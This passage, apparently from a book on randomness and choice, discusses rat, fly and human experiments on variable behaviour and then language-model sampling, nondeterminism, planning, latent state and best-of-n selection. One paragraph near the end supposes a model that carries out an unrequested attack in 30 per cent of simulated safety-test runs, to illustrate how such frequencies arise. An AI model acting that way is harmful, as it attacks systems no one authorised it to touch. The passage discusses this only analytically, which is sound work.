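A later experiment looked for a brain mechanism that switches random choice on and off. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer program tried to predict each choice from the rat's earlier behaviour. The rat got a reward only if it chose the port the program had not predicted. A rat choosing at random, with equal odds, would win half the time against any program, but a rat that worked out how the program made its predictions could win more often.

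Tervo and colleagues used three programs of increasing strength. Some rats eventually beat the weakest program 60 per cent of the time, too often for random choices and luck to explain, so they were probably anticipating its predictions. These rats won an average of 41.6 per cent of the time in their first session, but their choices contained patterns, so a better program could have beaten them more often. The researchers ran the strongest program on the same choices and found that the rats would have won only 30.6 per cent of the time. Rats that faced the strongest program produced fewer patterns, so they did about as well in their first session as those that faced the weakest.

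Tervo and colleagues tested whether the rats were still learning from their rewards by changing the game without any signal. A particular sequence, such as left-left-right, now always earned a reward. Repeating it perfectly would earn a reward on a third of choices, compared with about 16 per cent for choosing randomly. Rats that had faced the middle program found the sequence within three sessions. Rats that had faced the strongest one did not, although they had sometimes produced it by accident and been rewarded. Simple learning programs given the same information found the sequence, so the task was not impossibly hard.

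Tervo and colleagues traced this difference to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that seems to help animals model their surroundings. When they silenced the region with a drug, rats that knew the hidden sequence largely stopped producing it. Against the middle program, silencing raised the rats' success rate from 44.5 to 47.6 per cent, presumably because their attempts to outguess the program had made their choices easier to predict. Against the strongest program, silencing made no detectable difference, which suggests that the region was no longer guiding their choices.

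The region receives the chemical noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. Using genetically modified rats, Tervo and colleagues strengthened or weakened this input and again measured how well the rats found the hidden sequence:

| Program the rats had faced | Noradrenaline input | Rewards in the third session |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | Normal | 23.8% |
| Middle | Strengthened | 12.7% |
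| Strongest | Normal | 14.5% |
| Strongest | Weakened | 22.2% |

Strengthening the input made rats that would normally have learned the sequence behave like those that had faced the strongest program. Weakening it had the opposite effect. Each manipulated group had only five animals, but the researchers could switch the behaviour in both directions, which is much better evidence for a mechanism than a correlation would be.

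The experiment doesn't show where the randomness comes from. Tervo and colleagues think its source is mostly outside the anterior cingulate cortex, and they accept that no experiment can prove it is truly random. Against the strongest program, the rats won about 48 per cent of the time, slightly but reliably less than the 50 per cent expected from unbiased random choices, so the program could still predict them a little better than chance.

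The rats' control was also rather crude. They switched to random-like behaviour against an opponent they couldn't outguess, which was a good response. But they kept it up for at least three sessions after the game had changed, when paying attention to their rewards would have earned them more.

### Order in a fly's turns

Variability can be useful to an animal without being under its control. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) studied fruit flies that were tethered in place but could beat their wings and try to turn. The flies tried to turn even when nothing around them changed. Their turns came in clusters separated by long gaps, with a similar pattern over short and long periods. This resembles a Lévy flight, a random movement made up of many short steps and a few very long ones. Simple random noise would have made a turn equally likely at every moment,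 as with the decay of a radioactive atom.

The two kinds of randomness produce very different numbers of long gaps. Suppose a tenth of the gaps between turns last more than 10 seconds. If a turn is equally likely at every moment, only one gap in 10 billion will last more than 100 seconds. In a Lévy-like pattern, where the probability of a gap of length *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>−μ</sup>, one gap in 100 will last that long if μ is 2.

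Maye and colleagues concluded that the variability in the flies' behaviour comes from how their brains work, not just from noise in an otherwise predictable system. Lévy-like movement occurs in many species and is, in theory, a good way to search for scattered food, so natural selection may have favoured brains that produce it.

Even so, flies may not control their own randomness. In *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion*, researchers blocked activity in the brain and sensory neurons of crawling fruit fly larvae. The larvae still followed Lévy-like paths, with an average μ of 1.96, close to the theoretical optimum of 2 for finding sparse food. The circuits that drive crawling are apparently enough to produce these paths in larvae, though adult flies may produce their turns differently. Sorribes, Armendariz and colleagues (2011),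 in *The Origin of Behavioral Bursts in Decision-Making Circuitry*, likewise found that a single statistical distribution of the gaps between bouts of walking accounts for the bursts of activity in adult flies.

Flies also differ in their individual tendencies. In *Collective action or individual choice* (2021), Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of a group of flies walked into the bright arm of a maze and 30 per cent into the dark one. This split could mean that seven flies in ten always prefer light, or that every fly goes towards the light 70 per cent of the time. After retesting the flies, the researchers concluded that both individual character and spontaneity contribute. But neither this result nor the timing of the turns shows a fly becoming more or less variable because it has something to gain. The experiments on pigeons and rats are more relevant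 to control because they changed what the animals could gain, and the animals' variability changed too.

### The brain signal before a movement

Most of the evidence in people concerns movements made at no particular time and for no particular reason. Before such movements, electrodes on the scalp record a slow build-up of electrical activity called the readiness potential. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and his colleagues reported that it began about half a second before people flexed a wrist or finger, but that people said they felt the urge to move only about a fifth of a second before. Many writers took this to mean that the brain decides before the person does.

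Aaron Schurger and his colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012. They suggested that brain activity drifts up and down all the time, and that a movement begins when it happens to reach a threshold. Researchers usually line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them. Because activity must have been rising just before it reached the threshold, the average would show a gradual build-up even without an earlier decision to move.

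They modelled this with a leaky accumulator, which adds up its inputs but gradually loses what it has added. If *x* is the level of activity, its change over a short time Δt is

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here *I* is a steady input that represents the general urge to move at some point, *k* is the rate of leakage, *c* is the size of the noise and ξ is a random number. With invented values of 0.1 for *I*, 0.5 for *k* and 0.1 for *c*, the activity would settle at *I/k*, or 0.2, if there were no noise. With noise, it fluctuates around 0.2 with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*), or 0.1. If the threshold is 0.3, the steady input alone is too weak to start a movement, but the noise will eventually push the activity over the threshold.

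According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, the decision to move in this model comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of it. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a test of the model in which people pressed a button whenever they liked, but sometimes a sound told them to press it at once. If activity is always drifting, people should react fastest when the sound comes while activity is already near the threshold. Fast reactions did follow a slow build-up that had begun well before the sound, although nobody could have known when the sound would come.

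#### How much of the signal is noise?

Later work has added detail to the explanation but has not settled whether it is right. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger replaced the model's noise with a more realistic kind, in which the level at each moment is related to earlier levels. In 2024, Jake Gavenas and colleagues simulated a network of neurons whose random fluctuations produced build-ups about two seconds long. The simulation predicted that neurons whose firing rises together should already show related firing before the rise starts, and the researchers found this in recordings from people's brains.

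Other results suggest that the readiness potential is more than an average of noise. In 2020, Eoin Travers and colleagues searched recordings for similar build-ups at times when people weren't about to move. They found some, but these were no more common before voluntary actions than in periods when people weren't allowed to act. None matched the real signal in both its timing and its distribution over the scalp.

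Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people skipping a dull wait when they chose to with people skipping it when instructed. Brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before the self-initiated skips. An accumulator model could reproduce this if the noise decreased before the action. This would be a kind of control over variability inside the brain, but the experiment doesn't show that people reduce the noise in order to act.

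In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue that the evidence for noise is indirect and that a model with a deterministic build-up could explain the data similarly. They also point out that the steady input contributes more to the build-up than the noise does. In the example above, the steady input raises activity to 0.2, two-thirds of the way to the threshold.

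The input also matters for control. If a person can halve the input to 0.05 when she wants to move less often, activity will settle at 0.1, two standard deviations below the threshold instead of one, and she will usually wait much longer before moving. If she can double it to 0.2, activity will rise toward 0.4 and cross the threshold even without noise. So even if noise explains why she moved at one moment and not a second later, how often she moves could still depend on what she wants.

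### Arbitrary decisions and decisions that matter

Flexing a wrist at an arbitrary moment is a case of picking, because no reason favours one moment over another. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) asked whether the readiness potential also precedes decisions that people make for reasons. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a key for one of them. In the deliberate trials, their decision could determine which charity received a $1,000 donation. In the arbitrary trials, each charity would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

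The expected readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary decisions but not before the deliberate ones. Maoz and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations drive decisions that don't matter to a person, while her values drive those that do. Their computer model, in which the two influences worked separately, could reproduce the difference in readiness potential.

This makes it hard to draw conclusions about important decisions from Libet's experiments. It doesn't show that deliberate decisions are free of noise, because noise could affect how people weigh their reasons without producing this particular signal. The study had fewer than 20 participants, so the absence of a signal needs careful replication. The two conditions also involved different kinds of decision, so differences in thinking time or attention might have contributed.

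The deliberate trials included hard decisions between charities that a participant had rated similarly, and the readiness potential was absent before these too. This makes it harder to use the readiness potential as evidence for Kane's or Balaguer's torn decisions. Those are supposed to be undetermined and to matter to the person, but the readiness potential, which is associated with noise, appeared when the decision didn't matter.

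### When it pays to be random

There is a simple argument that a rational agent never needs to randomise. If option A has an expected value of 10 and option B one of 6, tossing a fair coin between them has an expected value of 8. More generally, taking A with probability *p* and B otherwise has an expected value of

p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(B)

which can never exceed the larger of V(A) and V(B). It equals the larger value only if the two are tied or *p* is 0 or 1. Tossing a coin is therefore harmless when there is a tie, and otherwise costs the agent something.

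In *Why Be Random?* (2021), Icard defends two reasons to randomise anyway. First, when someone is unsure what to do, the best-looking option she knows of may involve randomness. For example, an auditor who can't check every invoice may know that checking a random sample works well. Second, a random device can help an agent with limited memory, even if she is ideally rational in every other way.

An example that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997 shows why memory matters. A driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but the exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. If he always turns off, he gets 0, and if he never does, he gets 1. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected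 value is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

His expected payoff is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it is about 1.33, so he does better by randomising than by following either fixed rule. With a perfect memory he could take the second exit and get 4, so randomising only partly makes up for the memory he lacks.

#### Matching pennies

Memory also matters in matching pennies, the game that Tervo's rats were in effect playing. Two players each show one side of a coin. The guesser wins a penny if the coins match, and the evader wins a penny if they differ. If the evader shows heads with probability *p* and the guesser does so with probability *q*, the evader's average gain per round is

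−(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

An evader who shows heads with probability 0.5 breaks even on average, whatever the guesser does. An evader who shows heads 60 per cent of the time will lose an average of 20 pence over 100 rounds to a guesser who notices and always shows heads.

The simple argument against randomising still applies if the evader knows what the guesser will do. If the guesser keeps showing heads 60 per cent of the time, the evader should always show tails, which will gain 20 pence per 100 rounds on average, whereas tossing a coin would gain nothing. But if the evader follows a rule, an observant guesser may learn it. Suppose the evader is a deterministic machine whose moves depend only on its three bits of memory. It has eight possible states, so it must return to an earlier one within eight rounds and then repeat itself. Once the guesser has learned the cycle, the machine will lose every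 round. With a fair coin, the machine would need no memory and would break even on average.

An evader needs her moves to be unpredictable to her opponent, and chance is one way to achieve this. A pseudo-random sequence would work just as well if the opponent couldn't reconstruct it, but producing a long one takes memory. The Mersenne Twister, for example, stores nearly 20,000 bits.

People seem to randomise partly for this reason, though not always wisely. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* reports that players in a competitive game chose more randomly after losing a round. The more they did so, the less successful they were, against both simulated and real opponents. Random play keeps a player from being exploited by a strong opponent, but it also keeps the player from exploiting a weak one. As with Tervo's rats, it is a good fallback only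 for a player who can't outguess the opponent.

### Controlling the odds and controlling the outcome

Neuringer and Jensen mention that some submarine captains in the Second World War rolled dice to decide how sharply to turn, so that the enemy couldn't predict their course. Suppose a captain rolled the dice and turned by 40 degrees as a result. He had a good reason to roll them, and he presumably made sure that none of the possible turns would endanger the boat. But nothing he wanted or knew favoured 40 degrees over 20, and if the dice had landed differently, he would have turned by 20 degrees for the same reason.

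The captain controls how much his course varies and what it can include, but leaves each particular turn to chance. Rats can do something similar. In a 1994 experiment that Neuringer and Jensen describe, rats first earned food for varying their sequences of four lever presses, and produced all 16 possible sequences. The experimenters then rewarded only sequences that began with two presses on the right, and most of the rats' sequences came to begin that way. A rat that always began with two right presses and chose the other two at random would control half of the sequence, and the uncertainty about the whole sequence would fall from 4 bits to 2.

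Controlling the odds can give a system a good deal of control over what happens. A person who can set the probability of an action anywhere between 0 and 1 can make sure she does it by setting the probability to 1, but then nothing is left to chance. If she sets it to 0.5 so that an opponent can't predict her, she gives up control over which action she takes.

Neuringer and Jensen think that behaviour is voluntary when its predictability changes with its consequences. In support, they report that people watching simulated actors on a screen found them most like humans choosing voluntarily when the actors' behaviour became more or less variable as the rewards required. This is evidence about when behaviour looks voluntary. It fits the captain's decision to use dice very well, but it doesn't make the 40-degree turn any more his choice than a 20-degree turn would have been.

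Kane and O'Connor go further and think the agent herself settles the outcome. Tervo's rats came closest to randomness when their choices stopped depending on what had earned rewards, and Maoz's participants showed the signal associated with noise when their decision made no difference to the charities. These experiments support the idea that animals and people can use randomness for a purpose, but provide no evidence that they can also direct the random event itself.

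## Is a language model's answer settled before the random draw?

Engineers can return a language model to the exact state it was in before a choice, which no experimenter could do with Tervo's rats. Engineers can restore the text, the settings and the internal state of the random-number generator, then run the program again with everything the same or with one thing changed.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether she should tell her friend an unwelcome truth. If the model would recommend honesty whatever random numbers were drawn, its recommendation was settled before the draw, and the draw affects only the wording. If it would recommend honesty with some numbers and a lie with others, the draw determines which recommendation she gets.

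Engineers can't tell these cases apart if they restore everything, including the state of the random number generator, before each replay. A model that recommends honesty on 70 per cent of draws will then give the same recommendation in all 1,000 replays. Van Inwagen's replays of Alice produce a mixture because he supposes that nothing before her decision fixes it, whereas here the generator's state fixes the model's answer. To find out what the draw contributes, engineers have to restore everything else and let the draw vary.

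### Where the variation comes from

Simply sending the same request twice doesn't achieve this, because much besides the draw can change. This is especially true of AI agents in the engineers' sense, which are programs that use a language model to plan and to act through tools such as search engines and databases. Hydari and Iqbal separate the layers at which differences can enter:

| Layer | What can differ between runs | What engineers must fix to repeat a run |
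|---|---|---|
| Sampler | The pseudo-random draws | The state of the generator |
| Numerical and serving effects | Small changes in the scores | Software, hardware and how the server groups requests |
| Context | Instructions, memory, retrieved documents | The exact text the model receives |
| Control program | Retries, time limits, fallback rules | The program's rules and timing |
| Tools and surroundings | Web pages, databases, people's replies | Recorded responses |

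The running example is a system that handles refund disputes. In a toy version, the model gives a probability of 0.637 to looking up the customer's order, 0.202 to passing the case to a human, 0.142 to asking a question and 0.019 to refusing. A single draw can therefore determine what the system does first. The result of that action becomes part of the text for the next step, so two runs that start with different actions may end very differently.

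The system might also act differently on another day because the order database now shows that the parcel has arrived. In that case its behaviour depends on information relevant to the refund, much as Tracker's movements depended on where the food was. Variation between runs can be a sign of control or of chance, and we can't tell which by counting the different outcomes.

Fixing the seed takes care of only the first layer. If engineers fix the other layers too, nothing is left to vary. In slightly simplified notation, Hydari and Iqbal write the output of one call to the model as

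Y = D(P(S), R)

where S is what the model receives, P(S) is the set of probabilities it computes, R is the state of the generator and D is the sampling procedure. The output is then a function of its inputs, in the mathematical sense that the same inputs always give the same output.

They prove this by imagining two copies of a model that start with the same text and have their random number generators in the same state. The copies compute the same probabilities and the generators produce the same number, so both copies output the same token. Each copy then adds the token to its text and each generator moves on one step, so the copies still match and the same argument applies to every later token.

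LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, in which users can attach a seed to each request. This makes the output repeatable even at temperatures above zero.

### A thousand runs without a draw

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, when the program always takes the most probable token and makes no draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

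All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The answers split further after that.

The differences came from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order of its terms. For example, if we keep three significant digits and add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from the left, we get 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

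How busy a server is can slightly change the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher. A popular explanation for the variation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't what happens when a model generates text, since the same set of requests always gives the same results.

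When the researchers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, or about 62 per cent. LMSYS later reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent.

Like batch size, the number or version of the graphics processors can affect a model's responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes to a less accurate answer.

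The split between 992 and 8 reflects how often traffic on the server happened to decide a near tie, not the probability that the model gave to either phrase. Feynman's birthplace was settled. Because Queens is part of New York City, the rounding affected only how precisely the answer stated it.

Removing the random draw can even make a near tie more sensitive to incidental changes, such as a different batch size. Suppose one token scores 10.001 and its only rival 10.000, and changing the batch size reverses the two scores. At temperature zero, the program now picks the other token. At temperature 1, the first token's probability falls only from 0.50025 to 0.49975, so with the same random draw, the choice would change about once in 2,000 times.

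Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues suggest in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that such unrepeatable behaviour might be a basis for agency in AI. They attribute it partly to the arbitrary order in which parallel hardware carries out operations, the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. A bigger difficulty is that the rounding depended on how many other people were using the server, which had nothing to do with Feynman or with any goal the system might have. The engineers removed this source of variation without changing anything the model had learned, and it is hard to see how that could have removed any agency.

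### Is the sampler part of the model?

If "model" means only the part of the system that computes probabilities, the model never produces an answer, so something else has to settle every answer, even to "What is two plus two?" If "model" also includes the sampler and its random number generator, the model settles every answer, even those that depend entirely on the seed. As with the thermostat and its designers, what settles the answer seems to depend on where we draw the boundary.

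The issue matters for questions about what a model would have done. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers a model that has answered one prompt and asks what it might have answered to a different one. We could give it the other prompt. But if the random number generator is part of the system, perhaps we should also keep the same random number, since we are asking what would have happened on that occasion.

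Beckers calls this the literal interpretation because it describes the deterministic machine that actually runs. On the idealised interpretation, each token is drawn truly at random according to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't matter how the program produces the draw.

The literal interpretation has odd consequences. Suppose a program takes its seed from the clock, and someone ran it on Tuesday. If they had entered a different prompt, the program might have answered it differently on Tuesday than on Wednesday, even though the day of the week has nothing to do with either prompt. Someone who wants to understand the model presumably won't care about this difference.

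Knowing how often a model gives each answer isn't enough to settle these questions either. Imagine a model that says yes to one wording of a question 30 per cent of the time and to another wording 50 per cent of the time. It has just said yes to the first wording, and we want to know what the same draw would have given with the second. The program might turn draws into answers in either of these ways:

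| | First wording: yes if the draw is | Second wording: yes if the draw is | Answer to the second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | below 0.3 | below 0.5 | certainly yes |
| Program B | below 0.3 | 0.5 or above | certainly no |

The two programs give each answer equally often, so we could not tell them apart from any number of ordinary runs. This is a version of an example Beckers uses to show that a deterministic reading leaves such questions open unless we know how the sampler works.

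Two other research teams replaced the ordinary sampler with one designed to keep the answer to a changed prompt close to the actual answer. A different answer can replace the actual one only if the new prompt multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the actual answer's. Suppose that a model gave answer number 1 out of 1,000 equally probable answers, and that all 1,000 remain equally probable after the prompt changes. The teams' rule implies that the model would certainly have given number 1 again, whereas on Beckers's idealised interpretation each answer still has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

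Beckers accepts that the rule is useful for purposes such as comparing models efficiently. But he objects that it is a preference we add, and that the actual answer gives no evidence for it. He also points out that these teams assume they can replace the sampler without changing the model. On his view, the model includes sampling, and a different temperature in effect makes it a different model, but the particular generator only carries out the sampling.

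This seems the best way to describe a model's general behaviour. The literal interpretation is more informative about a single answer, because it identifies what made the difference. In the earlier example, the text was "She opened the", and a draw of 0.72 gave "letter" because the program listed "door" first, "letter" second and "window" third. If the list had been reversed, the same draw would have given "door". The output had a complete cause, but nothing in that cause favoured a letter over a door, so the token is more like the shopper's left-hand tin than like a choice.

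### Draws that matter and draws that don't

The random draw can often make almost no difference. If the best token scores 10 points more than the next one at temperature 1, it is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* reports that language models make nearly deterministic decisions under some conditions, even when the temperature is above zero. So we can't conclude that an answer was left to chance just because the model used a sampler.

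Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how much was still open before each draw. They gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, set the temperature to 1 and collected more than a million tokens. For each one, they calculated the entropy of the probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero if one token is certain and increases as the probability spreads over more tokens. It is the same kind of uncertainty that we measured in bits for Lefty and Tracker.

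For slightly more than half of the tokens, the entropy was below 0.01. If we use natural logarithms and there are only two candidates, an entropy of 0.01 means that one has a probability of nearly 0.999. Only a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60–40 split between two candidates. The word after "She opened the" would be in this fifth, since its entropy at temperature 1 is 0.83.

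The most uncertain tokens were often words that direct an argument, such as "however", "because", "suppose" and "wait". The most certain tended to complete a word, formula or piece of code that the model had already begun. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain tokens forks, because different continuations lead the reasoning in different directions.

To test this, they varied the temperature separately at the forks and elsewhere. Lowering it at the forks reduced the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved the scores, whereas raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense. They also trained models by rewarding correct answers, but let only the most uncertain fifth of tokens affect the training. Their largest model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 competition with this method than when trained on all the tokens. Training on only the other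 four-fifths made performance much worse.

The model benefits from randomness at the forks. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness helps by letting the reasoning branch in different directions. The random numbers carry no information about the mathematical problem, so the draws don't identify the right method. Like Neuringer's pigeons, the model does better by varying, though nothing about the problem explains why it took one branch rather than another.

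The random draw can change how a model reasons without changing its answer. Suppose a model begins a problem with algebra in 60 per cent of runs and with a numerical example in the other 40 per cent. If algebra leads to the correct answer 95 per cent of the time and the example 90 per cent of the time, the draw determines the method but usually does not change the answer.

The exact wording, however, will almost never be the same. At a 60–40 fork, the probability that two runs take the same branch is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the text contains 20 such forks, all independent, two runs will agree at every one only about once in 480,000 times. Because a settled answer can be worded in different ways, we have to compare the meaning of the answers. In the mathematical example, the answer looks settled, but the opening move seems to depend on the random draw.

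### A rhyme planned in advance

Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) presents evidence that, although a language model produces one token at a time, something about the end of a line can be settled before the model reaches it. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model produced a second line ending in "rabbit".

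The researchers used a method that picks out patterns in a model's internal activity and links them to words or ideas. They found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had produced any of the second. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the second line with "habit", and when they added a pattern for "green", it ended the line with "green". The rest of the line also changed to lead up to the new ending.

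The interventions are better evidence than the patterns alone, which might have been present without affecting anything. They suggest that the model's state at the line break made the difference to how the next line ended, which is the kind of control List requires. Several draws still came before the final word, but they mostly affected the words leading up to it. Of the cases considered here, this comes closest to a settled choice, because the ending was largely in place before the draw that produced it, and the model favoured a word that rhymed and suited the subject. The interventions don't show whether the model itself had any reason to rhyme.

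The plan didn't guarantee the ending, because patterns for two endings were present at the line break and an early draw could have led to the other one. Planning is also unusually useful in rhyming verse, where a poet who doesn't prepare for the last word is likely to get stuck. We therefore can't infer from this finding how often models settle the end of ordinary prose in advance. The finding also comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is much less capable than current models.

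### Thinking of a word

A model can also seem to have settled on something when it hasn't. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and his colleagues concluded that the model had never committed to one object. Its answers had narrowed the possibilities, and the last random draw selected one of those that remained.

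*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar doubt about numbers. A model's statement that it has a number in mind, and that the number isn't 4, doesn't show that it has one. But we can make ten copies of the conversation and ask about a different number from 1 to 10 in each. If the model has exactly one number in mind and answers truthfully, exactly one of the ten answers will be yes.

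Hoza (2025), in *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, found that both the model and the prompt's design significantly affected performance in one such game. A single failed game is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested four models more systematically. In each game, the model was supposed to think of a secret word while a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all fitted the answers so far. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest.

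The researchers compared models that saw only the public conversation with models that could also see their own earlier private reasoning. They also tried giving the models a short private note, which the system updated after each turn. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed:

| What the model could see | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
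| Public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Private reasoning as well | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| A private note as well | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The scores in the first row are about what we would expect if there were no secret word. A system that said yes to each of the five candidates with an independent probability of 0.2 would pass about 8 per cent of games (0.2 × 0.8⁴). When the models failed, GPT-OSS-120B often said yes to several words, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to say no to all of them, including the one it had revealed.

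Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from the conversation, didn't help. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student practising diagnosis. Keeping the private reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's score from 14 to 82 per cent, but Qwen3-32B's only from 12 to 16, so private memory was not always enough.

#### Must the model forget?

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model limited to the public conversation can't play the game properly. Suppose the player has discovered that the secret four-letter word ends in "zz", and both "jazz" and "fuzz" are still possible. The player asks whether the word contains an "a". The model must say yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model will say yes with the same probability in each. It therefore can't be certain to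 answer correctly in both, and more randomness won't help.

The proof assumes that either word could be the secret after the same conversation. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that always used "jazz" for four-letter words, since that model could work out the same secret again at every turn without remembering anything. Nor does it apply to a model that used a fixed rule to derive a less predictable word from the player's opening message. In the experiment, however, the four models didn't usually avoid the problem.

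Failing the test doesn't show that the model never selected a word. A person who lost her memory after every turn and had only a transcript to read would fail too, even if she had thought of a word at the start. These were reasoning models, so they may have written a word in their private reasoning, which the system then discarded.

A model with private reasoning can select a word at the start of the game, perhaps with the help of a random draw, and record it there. The record then guides the later answers, so later draws make little difference. If the model says "No, it isn't fuzz", that looks like a settled answer. Without the record, the same sentence looks like a new draw, weighted by what would be plausible in the conversation. The sampler works the same way in both cases, and the difference is whether anything preserves the first selection.

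Anthropic's rhyming model didn't need a private record of "rabbit", because it could still read the first line of the couplet, which favoured that word each time. A secret word in hangman is harder to recover, because nothing in the opening of the game favours "jazz" over thousands of other words. Models can therefore reconstruct a selection from the public text if the text gives a reason for it, but they need some form of memory to keep an arbitrary one.

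### Finding out when an answer was settled

An answer can be open at the beginning of a run and settled well before the end. To find out when this happened, engineers can restart the run from different points, using many new seeds each time. Suppose they do this with the question about telling a friend the truth, and get these invented results:

| Text the model has produced so far | Restarts that recommend honesty |
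|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| A sentence saying that the friend may be hurt | 45% |
| That sentence and another saying that she asked to know | 97% |

The recommendation was open before the model produced any text and almost settled by the end of the second sentence. The draws affected which considerations appeared in the text, and those considerations then made one recommendation very likely. This resembles the two-stage model of Alice's decision. The recommendation depended on a consideration relevant to the question, though that consideration came up partly by luck.

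The engineers could also check whether the second sentence mattered by removing it. If the share of honest recommendations fell to 45 per cent, the recommendation depended on the sentence. If the share stayed at 97 per cent, something else had determined the recommendation, and the sentence only looked like a reason. Neither test relies on the model's own explanation of its answer.

Safety test results often show only how many complete runs ended in a certain way. Suppose one model carries out an attack that nobody asked for in 30 per cent of simulated runs, and another does so in 6 per cent. The runs behind these frequencies are not exact replays, because the random draws, the serving conditions and the responses of the simulated environment can all differ between runs.

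A frequency of 30 per cent could therefore arise in several ways. One early draw might have that probability of sending a run towards an attack. There might be 20 independent moments at which an attack could begin, each with a probability of 1.8 per cent. Or the circumstances might settle the outcome of every run but differ between runs. The flies that divided 70–30 in the maze presented the same problem, but with a language model, engineers can restore a run to an intermediate point and change only the seed.

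Even without such tests, we can compare two models over many runs under similar conditions. The luck of the draw may explain why one run ended in an attack and another didn't, but it is a poor explanation of why one model attacked five times as often as the other. More likely, the models gave different probabilities to the steps that led to an attack, before the sampler drew anything.

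## Who has chosen when one party generates and another selects?

Suppose a model recommends honesty in 70 per cent of runs. If a second program picks the most honest of several answers, the answer it picks will recommend honesty more often than that. With four answers, the chance that at least one recommends honesty is 99 per cent.

On the two-stage model, chance supplies options and an orderly process chooses by selecting among them. This is easy to accept when both stages happen inside Alice, but here they belong to separate parties, which may have different makers and standards. If selecting is still choosing, the second program chose the answer, although it may be unable to write one. If the user had read the four answers herself and kept one, she would have chosen it, even if she had no idea beforehand what to say.

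### Keeping the best of sixteen

Engineers call the simplest arrangement of this kind best-of-n. A generator produces *n* candidates, a scorer ranks them, and the system keeps the highest-ranked one. The scorer may be a program that tests whether code works, a model that predicts which answers people will like, or a person.

Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 10 per cent of attempts, and the scorer can always recognise a correct solution. If the model makes 16 independent attempts, the probability that at least one is correct is

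1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup> = 0.81

The success rate rises from 10 to 81 per cent, although each of the model's programming attempts is as likely to fail as before.

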